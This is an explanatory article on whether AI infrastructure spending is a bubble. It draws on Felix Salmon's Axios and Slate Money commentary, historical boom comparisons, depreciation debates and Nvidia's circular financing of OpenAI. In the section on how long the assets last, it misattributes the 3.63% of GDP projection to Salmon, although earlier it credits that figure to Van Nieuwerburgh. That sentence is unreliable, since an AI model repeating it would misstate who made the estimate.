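# Felix Salmon on whether AI investment is a bubble

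## Felix Salmon and the three booms that AI is compared with

Felix Salmon is a British-American financial journalist. He began blogging about finance in 1999, wrote for Reuters until 2014, and has hosted Slate Money, a weekly podcast on business and finance, since May 2014. In 2018 he became chief financial correspondent at the news site Axios, where he also wrote a weekly column on markets. He left Axios in May 2025 and started at Bloomberg that September. Since 2023 he has written and talked about the very large sums technology companies are spending on artificial intelligence and whether that spending is a bubble.

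Salmon had covered a suspected bubble before. In June 2007, with the investment bank Bear Stearns in trouble over mortgage debt, he described in *Unpacking the Risks in the CDO Market* how defaults on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit) could become a general credit crunch. The losses might spread to collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, which pool other debts and pay investors in slices of differing risk. Holders might then sell, new lending would dry up, and subprime borrowers who could no longer refinance would default in larger numbers. He thought each risk was real but the links between them "far from clear", and he saw cause for concern but not panic. His complaint was about missing evidence, and he did not argue, as some summaries suggest, that nobody could predict such a crisis from first principles. In *When Papers Promise But Don't Deliver, CDO Edition*,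 he wrote that he could not find an academic paper's advertised finding, that falling house prices would cause losses on highly rated CDOs, anywhere in the paper. In *Blogging Risks in the CDO Market*, he recommended "extreme skepticism" toward CDO horror stories, because he doubted one investor's account of CDOs built entirely from low-rated subprime debt and still rated mostly investment grade. He added that systemic shocks tend to come from somewhere unexpected, so the currency mix of Middle Eastern oil money might prove more dangerous than subprime mortgages. The 2008 crisis did come from subprime mortgages, by roughly the route he had described.

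Whether AI investment is a bubble is disputed. Nolan (2025), in *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs*, quotes a definition from Azeem Azhar, an analyst who runs the technology newsletter Exponential View. Azhar says that in a bubble, valuations drift away from what the assets can realistically earn, while in a boom the earnings eventually catch up. The two look alike until the earnings arrive or fail to. Capital expenditure (capex) is money a company spends on long-lived assets, which here means data centers and the chips inside them. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta.

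Optimists and pessimists both argue from history, and three American booms come up repeatedly. Salmon was making such comparisons before he joined Bloomberg.

### Railroads, fiber and dot-com shares

Between 1865 and 1872 the American railroad network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles, according to Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*. Stock markets were small, so the companies raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds, on which they owed interest whether or not their trains were full. Many trains ran below capacity because companies had built duplicate lines and lines through thinly populated country. In the fall of 1872, only about 100 of some 350 companies paid their shareholders a dividend.

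The collapse began with the banker Jay Cooke, who had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a railroad from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. By early 1873 he had raised $14 million, and he began to fill the gap with his depositors' money, which they could withdraw at any time. On September 18, 1873, the large New York banks stopped lending to him and his bank closed. The stock exchange shut for ten days. Within two years, a third of the country's railroad bonds had stopped paying interest.

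The track stayed in place through two more construction booms and busts, and the railroads supported American growth for half a century. Track from the 1880s was still earning money in the 1920s. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, explains why the owners gained so little from that growth. Railroads charged by weight and distance, so when access to Chicago made an Iowa farm more productive, the farmer kept most of the gain.

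Telecom companies followed the same pattern from 1998 to 2000, when they spent over $100 billion laying fiber-optic cable across the United States because they expected internet traffic to grow explosively (IEEE ComSoc, *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure*, 2025). They too borrowed heavily, partly from the firms that sold them the equipment. Traffic grew far more slowly than capacity, and much of the cable lay unused. Several of the new local carriers went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and WorldCom's failure in 2002 was the largest corporate bankruptcy up to that time. Survivors such as Level 3 bought the assets of failed rivals. Much of the fiber is still in service, and Kshirsagar credits it with making streaming, online shopping and cloud computing possible.

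The dot-com boom overlapped with the fiber boom, but its investors bought shares in internet companies, many of which had never made a profit. At its peak in March 2000, the Nasdaq index, where most of these companies traded, stood at about 72 times annual earnings. The fashion retailer Boo.com raised $135 million, built a website that hardly worked on the internet connections of the time, and collapsed within 18 months of receiving the money. Shareholders bore most of the losses. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value and did not pass its old high until 2015. Little physical infrastructure was at stake, but some of the companies lasted. Amazon's revenue rose from $2.76 billion in 2000 to $3.12 billion in 2001, while investors were fleeing the sector. Investors were right that people would shop online, but buying the shares in early 2000 remained a mistake for many years.

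People remember these booms partly because they crashed, which makes them a biased sample. For *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026), William Gildea went through nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found some 200 booms that required a physical buildout, including British bicycles in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Three in four ended in a bust, with share prices down a median 58% within three years of the peak. The well-known cases are therefore typical, though about fifty of the booms did not end in a bust.

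### Spending against revenue, and spending against GDP

How large is the AI boom beside the older ones? In 2025 two common yardsticks gave opposite answers.

Azhar divided each industry's yearly capital expenditure by its yearly revenue. Thompson (2025), in *Why AI Is Not a Bubble*, reports Azhar's round figures for 2025 as about $400 billion of spending on AI data centers and about $60 billion of AI revenue, a ratio of 6.7. Azhar's more exact spending figure was $370 billion, which gives 6.2, so the ratio is usually given as "6 to 7". His ratio is about 4 for telecom in the fiber years and about 2 for the railroads of the early 1870s. AI's ratio was therefore more than three times that of the railroads just before the crash of 1873.

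Paul Kedrosky, an investor, writer and prominent skeptic of the AI boom, estimated that spending on AI data centers, as a share of GDP, was around 20% of the railroad peak and rising quickly, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted in July. Azhar's numbers give a similar figure. He assigned about 70% of the $370 billion to the United States, which is $259 billion, or about 0.9% of American GDP. He put the railroad peak at about 4% in 1872. Dividing 0.9 by 4 gives 22%.

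One man's data can therefore make AI look three times as extreme as the railroads or less than a quarter as large. Both results are arithmetically sound, because the two yardsticks are linked:

capex ÷ revenue = (capex as a share of GDP) ÷ (revenue as a share of GDP)

- Railroads, 1872: 4% ÷ 2% = 2
- AI, 2025: 0.9% ÷ 0.15% = 6

The revenue shares here are derived from Azhar's other figures, assuming that his worldwide ratio for AI also holds for the United States. Railroads in 1872 were an established business with revenue of around 2% of GDP, and AI's share was about a thirteenth of that. A very young industry can be expected to have a high ratio of spending to revenue, and how alarming the ratio is depends on how fast revenue is growing. Azhar estimated that railroad revenue was growing 22% a year before the crash and telecom revenue 16%, whereas AI revenue was roughly doubling each year.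 If spending had stayed constant, one more doubling would have cut the AI ratio from 6 to 3. Spending as a share of GDP indicates how much of the economy would suffer if the spending stopped.

As spending changed in 2026, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Early in the year, Azhar reported in *Why $650 billion in AI investment is not a bubble* that the ratio had fallen from 6.1 to 4.7 in five months. Monthly AI revenue had grown from $772 million in January 2024 to $13.8 billion in December 2025, and he expected the ratio to drop below 3 by the second quarter. Comparisons with his earliest figures need care because, as Nolan noted, he had switched in the fall of 2025 from forecasts to actual results for the previous twelve months.

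By November 2026 his newsletter had a more favorable estimate, from Warren and Gildea, that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. This test is much easier to pass than Azhar's ratio because it compares revenue with one year's share of the cost of finished buildings and chips, and leaves out everything still under construction. To also cover the data centers committed for the next two years, revenue would have to grow 64% a year, reaching 2.7 times its current level. AI revenue has grown faster than that so far, but from a much smaller base.

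The boom no longer looks small relative to GDP. Azhar put AI capital expenditure at 1.6% of GDP in early 2026. In June, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reported a forecast by the research firm TS Lombard that the United States would account for more than 80% of $800 billion in worldwide spending, or more than $640 billion.

The highest estimate comes from the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh. Columbia Business School earlier reported his figure as about 2.8% of GDP a year. By September, his *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) had raised it to an average of 3.63% for 2025 to 2032, or $10.3 trillion in total. His averages for the older booms are well below that, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

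| Boom | Share of US GDP per year | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads, average 1870–1890 | 2.24% | Van Nieuwerburgh, in EconoTimes |
| Railroads, peak in the early 1870s | about 4% / nearly 5% | Azhar / Ahamed |
| Telecom and fiber, average 1996–2003 | 1.10% | Van Nieuwerburgh, in EconoTimes |
| AI, 2025 | about 0.9% | Azhar |
| AI, early 2026 | 1.6% | Azhar |
| AI, forecast for 2026 | about 2% | TS Lombard, in Roeloffs |
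| AI, projected average 2025–2032 | 3.63% | Van Nieuwerburgh |

The last row is a projection, and most of the money in it is still unspent. It also compares averages, and its 3.63% is still below the railroads' best single year. Van Nieuwerburgh has said that he assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that his railroad estimate may be too low because it omits locomotives and rolling stock. Even so, Kedrosky's "20%" is long out of date. TS Lombard's 2% for 2026 puts AI spending at 40 to 50% of the railroad peak and nearly twice the telecom average.

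Neither yardstick shows who would bear the losses. In *The AI spending boom doesn’t (entirely) deserve comparisons to past frenzies*, published in September 2025, Liz Hoffman (2025) thought this was where AI differed most from its predecessors. Railroad and telecom builders borrowed and took their lenders down with them. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were mostly spending profits from their existing businesses, so Hoffman called the boom "funded, not financed". That argument has weakened quickly. In *Financing the AI boom*, published in January 2026, the Bank for International Settlements economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected the companies to turn from cash flow to debt, with private credit funds playing a growing part. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the capital expenditure of Oracle and the four hyperscalers at more than $400 billion in 2025 and more than $800 billion in 2026, which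 for the first time exceeds the cash their operations bring in. Ahamed sees in this the beginnings of Cooke's position, in which long projects depend on outside lenders continuing to lend.

### How long the assets last

The main objection to all three analogies is that AI chips do not last long. Kedrosky, in the passage Willison quoted, wrote that "we aren’t building century-long infrastructure" and called data centers short-lived facilities that need frequent new hardware. Kshirsagar puts the chips' useful life at one to three years. After the earlier busts, newcomers could buy track or fiber cheaply and use it for decades. A newcomer who bought a bankrupt data center full of two-year-old chips would struggle to compete, because the hyperscalers would by then be running better ones.

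The short life of AI chips also changes how to read the measures used to compare these booms. Once a railroad had laid its track, it only had to maintain it, but a data center owner whose chips last five years has to replace a fifth of them every year to keep the same number running.

The same question affects reported profits through depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over the years it is expected to be useful. A company that buys $30 billion of chips charges $6 billion a year against profit if it spreads the cost over five years, or $10 billion a year over three. Thompson writes that the big technology companies typically use five years, while most analysts expect them to replace their most advanced chips after two or three. Nolan reported that Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the housing market before 2008, claimed in November 2025 that such accounting would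 inflate the industry's profits by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Azhar, however, points out that some A100 chips are still in use after six years, which is hard to reconcile with a life of one to three years. He explains that computing capacity is so scarce that every chip has paying customers. Capacity would no longer be scarce after a bust, so the old A100s are good evidence that chips remain usable for longer than the pessimists say, but not that they would be worth much in a crash.

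A more common reply is that the buildings, cooling and power connections around the chips can last two or three decades. *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, calls AI a "productive bubble" for this reason and predicts that the infrastructure will outlast the firms paying for it.

The strength of this reply depends on how the spending splits between chips and everything else, and the estimates conflict. Azhar and his colleague Nathan Warren put short-lived equipment at about a third of the spending, a figure repeated in the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI's double bubble trouble*. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures put it at about two thirds. His typical 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on computing equipment, $2.2 billion on the building and $0.4 billion on power. Some of the gap may come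 from what each estimate includes, since hyperscalers also build things other than AI campuses. For a campus built to train AI, Van Nieuwerburgh's itemized costs are the better guide, and they imply that only about a third of the money goes into long-lived assets.

A third of this boom would be about 1.15% of GDP a year, based on Salmon's projected total of 3.63%. That is slightly more than the whole telecom and fiber boom by his measure. Later users may not be able to take over that third as easily as they took over fiber. Racks of ordinary servers drew 5 to 10 kilowatts each, and current AI racks draw well over 100, so many older data centers cannot house them without extensive rebuilding. Today's buildings could face the same problem with the chips of the 2030s. The power connections seem more likely to remain useful, but they account for the smallest share of the spending.

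Kshirsagar also doubts that the gains would spread as widely as they did in the earlier booms, even if the chips lasted. The hyperscalers sell AI products of their own, charge other companies by usage, and can see which of their customers' products are succeeding, whereas railroads did not farm and telecom carriers did not run the successful websites. The hyperscalers may therefore be able to keep gains that earlier owners could not, which would make the investment more likely to pay off but leave less of the benefit for everyone else. His best hope for a lasting public benefit is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which would remain available if the company that trained them went bankrupt.

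## What Salmon wrote and said from 2023 to August 2025

At Axios, Salmon covered the AI boom mostly in short news articles. He certainly wrote two that bear on AI investment. The first, from November 2023, is about the crisis at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The second, from the summer of 2024, is about Microsoft's spending and the share price of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. In January 2025 he contributed to an article about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap AI model had just set off a crash in technology shares, and he probably wrote another that appeared the next day. His author page, Axios' *Felix Salmon*, lists one more article, from May 2025, about whether AI could end the boom in exchange-traded funds.

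Axios also published stronger opinions than these, but they should not be credited to Salmon. In February 2024, Axios' *Nvidia's $2 trillion market cap looks bubbly* (2024) compared Nvidia's share price with the dot-com shares of 1999 and warned that demand for its chips was "probably at its peak right now". Nothing connects Salmon with that article, and the forecast was wrong. Two years later Nvidia reported record sales, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected at least $1 trillion of revenue from its newest chips through 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia's race to outpace physics* (2026). Axios' *For AI and stock bubbles, the party has to stop sometime* (2025) likened investors' faith in AI to earlier rushes "from railroads to websites with sock puppet mascots", but it came out in August 2025, and Salmon had left at the end of May, as Roush (2025) reported in *Bloomberg hires Salmon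 as senior writer*.

### OpenAI's board crisis, November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and the board belonged to the nonprofit. Salmon explained the crisis the following Monday in Axios' *How tensions over profitability at OpenAI turned into a full-blown crisis* (2023), which Fortune (2023) quoted and attributed to him.

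Salmon wrote that plenty of nonprofits own companies, such as Newman's Own and the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. The company makes money and the nonprofit spends it. OpenAI's subsidiary had no profits to hand over. The nonprofit wanted the subsidiary to develop safe AI, which was a reason to release fewer products. But the subsidiary existed because the research was so expensive, and to pay for that research it had to sell products and give investors such as Microsoft privileged access.

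Salmon counted four centers of power at OpenAI, whose interests did not fully match: the board, the senior managers, the employees and the outside investors. Almost all the employees worked for the for-profit side and looked forward to selling some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Employees who thought the company was becoming too commercial had been leaving since 2020, so those who remained mostly supported Altman. Even Emmett Shear, whom the board had just brought in to run the company, said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing the models. Salmon concluded that "capitalist imperatives" were so deeply embedded in OpenAI that they were "probably impossible to expunge".

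For this to hold, the research had to remain too expensive to do without investors, and the employees and investors had to have more leverage than the board. Both turned out to be true. Altman returned as chief executive within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. In October 2025, employees sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion, nearly six times the 2023 figure, making OpenAI the world's most valuable startup (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*).

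Salmon's argument was about who would control OpenAI, and it gives a reason to expect the company to keep raising and spending money whether or not the spending pays off. He did not say whether OpenAI was worth $86 billion. The later valuation does not settle that question, because it shows that other investors were willing to pay more, which also happens in a bubble.

### Microsoft's spending and Nvidia's shares, summer 2024

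On Tuesday, July 30, 2024, Nvidia's shares closed at $103.73, 26% below their June record. Microsoft then announced capital expenditure of $19 billion for the previous quarter, nearly all of it on cloud and AI infrastructure. That was more than investors had expected, and Nvidia's shares jumped because much of the money was likely to go toward Nvidia's chips.

In a short 2024 piece for Axios, *How Microsoft's earnings juiced Nvidia's stock*, Salmon calculated that Microsoft was spending $300 million per business day. He wrote that Microsoft and Nvidia had been the "joint avatars" of the AI stock boom, though since the start of 2023 Microsoft's shares had risen 74% and Nvidia's 701%. He took Wednesday's trading as a sign that the market was "beginning to concentrate on cash flow", and thought the two companies' fortunes might no longer be entirely aligned.

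The reasoning depends on the difference between profit and free cash flow, the cash a business has left after capital expenditure. When Microsoft buys chips, Nvidia books the sale at once. Microsoft's cash falls when it pays, but its profit falls only gradually, through depreciation. If all $19 billion had gone on chips with a five-year life, the purchase would have reduced Microsoft's first-year profit by $3.8 billion and its first-year free cash flow by $19 billion. An investor who looks at profit will therefore see a spending boom as good for both companies for quite a while, even though cash flow shows money moving from Microsoft to Nvidia.

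One day of trading is weak evidence that investors had shifted their focus. Nvidia's shares would have jumped anyway, because a very large customer was buying more than anyone had expected. A fall in Microsoft's share price as its spending grew would be better evidence.

For a time, they may have done so. By late July 2026, Microsoft's shares had fallen nearly 30% from their October 2025 high, according to Fortune's *Microsoft’s stock has biggest one-day gain since 2008* (2026), though spending may not have been the only cause. On July 30, exactly two years after the results Salmon wrote about, the shares rose 16%, adding about $450 billion to the company's market value. Microsoft had reported strong growth in Azure, its cloud business, which Axios (2026) took as a sign that the AI investments were paying off.

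That rise suggests investors were mainly worried about whether the spending would bring in revenue, and would accept the loss of cash once it did. By early June 2026, they had also bought $255 billion of new shares and bonds that year from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). The companies planned to spend an average of about $150 billion each on AI data centers that year, roughly twice Microsoft's annualized spending in its surprising quarter in 2024.

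Salmon was therefore early in pointing to cash flow, which later became one of the main worries about the boom. He was less clearly right that investors had already begun to care about it. The article mentions no earlier boom and quotes no bulls or skeptics.

### The DeepSeek share fall, January 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match or beat the best American ones at a small fraction of the cost. AI shares crashed on January 27, and Nvidia alone lost $600 billion of market value.

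Axios's *The anatomy of a bubble bursting* (2025), published that day, credits Salmon at the end as a contributor, not as the main author. Its title comes closer to calling AI a bubble than any other article from these years with his name on it, but he may not have chosen the title or the argument. The article argued that a few companies were driving the whole stock market, so a small shock could do great damage. DeepSeek had spent "a mere $6 million", while its American rivals had spent billions. If that was right, it was hard to see why anyone should pay for Stargate, a plan announced the week before to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure over five years.

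The comparison was misleading, because the $6 million covered only a final training run, not earlier research or the cost of buying the chips. The article did report some uncertainty that day. Nancy Tengler, who runs an investment firm, was waiting to learn whether the claims about DeepSeek were true. Mark Klein, chief executive of the investment fund SuRo Capital, thought cheaper training could reduce demand for Nvidia's best chips but might equally bring in new customers who wanted to train their own models.

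On Tuesday, Axios Markets led with a more cheerful article, saying it would "take the other side of the argument" (Axios, 2025). Salmon, one of the newsletter's regular writers, probably wrote the article, but this is unconfirmed, so its opinions cannot safely be counted as his.

The website version, Axios' *DeepSeek's great news for the corporate world* (2025), began with the pattern of Monday's losses. Each stock index had fallen roughly in proportion to Nvidia's weight in it. The Dow Jones, where that weight was small, rose, and Apple gained more than $100 billion. Investors apparently still believed in AI but had decided that it would be cheaper, which was bad for companies selling chips and electricity and good for companies that would otherwise have had to buy them.

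According to the article, investors had until then believed in "positive returns to scale": the bigger an AI company gets, the harder it is to compete with and the higher its margins. That belief justified putting billions into OpenAI and rewarding any company that announced a large purchase of Nvidia chips. If a small Chinese firm could build a state-of-the-art model with fewer and weaker chips, size gave much less protection. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were expected to make over $300 billion in capital expenditures in 2025, and the author was sure all four were now asking whether they could get the same results for less.

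The bull in the article was Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert. He argued that anyone who still believed in AI should be pleased, since each dollar invested would now buy more performance. The skeptic was Dan Primack, an Axios colleague who had written Axios' *DeepSeek resets the board* (2025) the day before. Primack feared that if powerful AI became cheap for everyone, Silicon Valley might never see a return on its enormous investment in foundational models. Both could be right, because a technology can be very useful and still make little money for the people who financed it, as the railroads' shareholders found. The article sided with the customers, since many more companies were looking to buy AI than to sell it.

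Two predictions followed from this argument. One, that demand for Nvidia's chips and for electricity would suffer, quickly proved wrong. By Friday, Meta and Microsoft had both repeated that they would spend tens of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure that year, according to Blockworks. A year later, analysts wrote in a note quoted by Fortune (2026) that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure had beaten the forecasts of January 2025 by 50 percentage points.

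A possible reason was already in circulation that week. Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* (2025), which appeared on the Wednesday, explained the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after James Watt's steam engine made coal go further. The efficient engine was worth using in many more places. For AI, the condition is easy to state:

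total spending = price per unit of computing × units used

If the price of AI falls by 90%, use must grow more than tenfold for total spending to rise. Nouriel Roubini, a New York University economist known for gloomy forecasts, expected cheaper AI to "massively increase demand", and energy analysts at Morgan Stanley agreed. Chevron and GE Vernova announced power plants for data centers the day after energy shares lost more than $40 billion.

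Prices kept falling. In the summer of 2026 DeepSeek released another model, V4 Flash, which produces large amounts of computer code for pennies, and Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) described some of the world's smartest software as fast becoming a commodity. Investment rose as prices fell, as the Jevons paradox predicts, but fear of being overtaken would also keep companies building, and the analysts quoted in Fortune called the spending an arms race. Azure's growth is better evidence for the paradox, because it comes from paying customers.

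The other prediction was that companies buying AI would gain. Axios' *Tuesday's economy stories* (2025) quoted a report that businesses were "champing at the bit" to use R1 because it cost so little compared with American models. But a low price only helps a company that has a profitable use for the product, and if all its competitors get the same discount, its customers may end up with most of the benefit. The same edition quoted Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who studies productivity, who had warned at Davos four days before the crash that "billions of dollars are being wasted" on AI and that the investments were not yet turning into business value. He thought this was normal for a major technology. With electricity, steam engines and early computers, productivity sometimes got worse before it got better, because companies first had to work out where the technology was useful.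 On his account, the buyers' gains might well arrive, but cheaper models would do little to speed them up.

The article also divided the world into buyers and sellers of AI, and the hyperscalers are both. Cheaper AI could save them money on chips, but it could also reduce what they can charge to rent out computing power. Microsoft's results in July 2026 suggest that growing use has more than made up for lower prices in the cloud business. Those results offer little evidence about Primack's worry, which concerned the companies that build the models.

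### Whether his view moved

The articles that are certainly Salmon's show no change of mind. In November 2023 he thought the profit motive at OpenAI was "probably impossible to expunge", and in the summer of 2024 he saw a market "beginning to concentrate on cash flow". The first remark is about who controls an AI company, and the second is about how investors value two others. He did not say in either article whether AI investment was a bubble.

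## The Nvidia–OpenAI deal and circular financing

On the September 27, 2025, episode of Slate Money, Salmon introduced the Nvidia–OpenAI deal by asking whether AI's financing was circular. Five days earlier, Nvidia had announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of its customers. Salmon had described money moving from Microsoft to Nvidia in 2024, and he now raised the possibility that some of the money reaching Nvidia had come from Nvidia itself. He was speaking with his co-hosts, Elizabeth Spiers and Emily Peck, and a guest, Max Chafkin of Bloomberg.

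According to the notes for the Slate Money episode *Three-Headed AI Unicorn*, the four discussed why the deal "might feed the argument that the AI boom is a bubble". The notes do not attribute a position to any of them. Slate also ran the episode under the headline "Have We Reached Peak AI Bubble?", but that is not evidence of Salmon's view, and his own question left the answer open. Even if he had answered yes, that would not have made him a pessimist, since suppliers in many healthy industries help their customers pay.

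### The terms

The German broadcaster DW describes circular financing as one company investing in or lending to another, which then buys the first company's products. The September plan, a nonbinding letter of intent, fits that description. OpenAI would build data centers with at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, containing millions of chips, according to the joint announcement from OpenAI (2025). Nvidia intended to pay its $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed", with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. Ten gigawatts would power more than 8 million American homes.

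RTÉ's *Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI* cites a person close to OpenAI who described two linked transactions: Nvidia would pay cash for non-voting OpenAI shares, and OpenAI could then spend the cash on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would invest the first $10 billion once the companies signed a definitive purchase agreement. In *Circular Financing*, the venture investor Tunguz (2025) described ten installments of $10 billion, the first at OpenAI's $500 billion valuation and the rest at its valuation at the time of each installment.

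### One installment through the loop

At a valuation of $500 billion, $10 billion buys about 2% of OpenAI. The research firm New Street estimated that each $10 billion Nvidia invests would bring it $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments (Kahn, 2025, *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*). Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so chips that sell for $35 billion cost it about $8.75 billion. If OpenAI bought them outright and expected them to last five years, the two companies would record roughly the following.

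| Step | Nvidia | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys shares | $10 billion less cash, and an investment worth $10 billion; no expense | $10 billion more cash, and new shares outstanding; no revenue |
| OpenAI buys chips | $35 billion of revenue, $8.75 billion of costs, $26.25 billion of gross profit | $35 billion less cash, and equipment worth $35 billion |
| Each of the next five years | Nothing more from this sale | $7 billion of depreciation |

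Nvidia's profit does not fall when it invests the $10 billion, but it rises when the money comes back as revenue. Nvidia would report $7.5 billion of gross profit on those sales, yet it would have $2.5 billion less cash than before, because it had to make the chips. In exchange it would hold OpenAI shares, so the value of that profit depends on what the shares are worth.

OpenAI would have to get the other $25 billion from its customers, other investors or lenders. With that money included, Nvidia would be $16.25 billion ahead in cash, even if OpenAI failed the next day and the shares became worthless. Whoever supplied the $25 billion would bear most of the loss.

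Kahn reported that OpenAI would lease the chips, which would shift much of that risk to Nvidia. If OpenAI paid the same $35 billion as rent over five years, Nvidia would receive $7 billion in the first year, after paying $10 billion for the shares and $8.75 billion to make the chips. If OpenAI failed at that point, Nvidia would be $11.75 billion short and would own a large stock of year-old chips when demand for them had weakened. Nvidia would also record the chips' depreciation, while OpenAI would record rent.

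### Demand that the supplier pays for

The skeptics' concern went beyond OpenAI. Kahn described a web of deals in which Nvidia was investor, supplier and customer at once. CoreWeave, which rents out data center capacity, had spent about $7.5 billion on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave and had agreed, in a $6.3 billion deal, to buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. A smaller firm, Lambda, had borrowed money to buy Nvidia chips, using the chips as collateral. Nvidia then agreed to pay Lambda $1.3 billion over four years to rent about 10,000 of them back. Because Nvidia agreed to rent back chips it had sold, its sales to Lambda are weak evidence that anyone else wants the computing power.

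Nvidia's backing also attracts other people's money. Startups had paid as much as 15% interest to finance data centers, while a company like Microsoft might pay 6% to 9%. Nvidia's stakes let OpenAI and CoreWeave borrow at rates closer to Microsoft's. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared Nvidia's backing to parents co-signing a mortgage and called the deals "bubble-like behavior".

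Lucent was the largest North American equipment maker among those that lent to telecom companies around 2000. By Tunguz's count, it committed $8.1 billion to such financing, or 24% of a year's revenue. Nortel extended $3.1 billion and Cisco promised $2.4 billion. Lucent had pledged $2 billion to WinStar, one of the new local carriers. When WinStar ran short of money, Lucent refused to provide a final $90 million. WinStar filed for bankruptcy, and Lucent wrote off $700 million. Over 2001 and 2002, Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad loans to customers.

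Lucent lost far more in sales. Its revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002, partly because it spun off some businesses and partly because its customers had gone bankrupt or stopped building. If Nvidia's position is similar, most of its losses would come from lost orders, including those from companies it had never financed, so the amount it has invested in its customers is a poor guide to what it could lose.

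### Real users and a rich supplier

In an Asia Times (2025) article, the economics writer Noah Smith separated two fears about these deals. One is that they inflate revenue and mislead investors. The other is that they tie the fortunes of all the AI companies together, so that one failure spreads.

On the first fear, he asked whether the deals were vendor financing or round-tripping. A supplier that offers vendor financing helps pay for something the customer wants to use. In round-tripping, two companies buy from each other to make both look busier. The fiber company Global Crossing did this before it went bankrupt. It paid other companies for services, and they agreed to buy equipment of exactly equal value. The OpenAI plan looks much more like vendor financing. The companies announced it publicly, and OpenAI had more than 700 million weekly users, whose questions take many chips to answer.

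Tunguz pointed to further differences from 2000. Much of the fiber had gone unused, whereas Microsoft and Amazon were reporting shortages of AI capacity. Lucent's operations generated about $300 million of cash in its 2000 fiscal year, adjusted for inflation, while Nvidia's generated more than $50 billion a year. Lucent had also manipulated more than $1.1 billion of revenue, but Tunguz found no evidence of similar manipulation at Nvidia. In *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?*, UBS judged the circular deals significant but "not overwhelming".

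These arguments work well for Nvidia and its largest customers but less well for OpenAI. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together generated $451 billion of operating cash in 2024 and could buy chips without Nvidia's help. OpenAI lost $4.7 billion in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $4.3 billion, though nearly half of the loss was stock compensation. At that rate, $35 billion of chips would have cost it about four years' revenue, and the plan called for ten such purchases. OpenAI had real users, but investors had to pay for most of what they used.

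The second fear is harder to dismiss, because it could come true even if no one has done anything improper. Hoffman, whose case for the boom rested on the big companies' profits, conceded that a steep fall in their shares could force investors who had borrowed against those shares to sell other assets, such as Treasury bonds. A supplier that owns part of its customers creates another way for losses to spread.

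### What became of the $100 billion

The letter of intent never became a $100 billion investment. In December 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, acknowledged the deal was still not final (Roytburg, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*, 2025). In February 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive, told reporters in Taipei that "it was never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). A month later he said $100 billion was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment*, 2026). Nvidia settled on $30 billion, as part of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round.

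In late July, Nvidia was weighing a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data center in Ohio and, separately, a plan to finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning. The price of insuring its bonds against default made its largest intraday jump since active trading in that insurance began the previous November.

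Hong (2026) reported in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* that the guarantee Nvidia announced in August was smaller, at up to $105 billion. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment firm SoftBank, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, according to NVIDIA (2026). Nvidia's support covers the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 of a planned 8 gigawatts. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia's equipment there.

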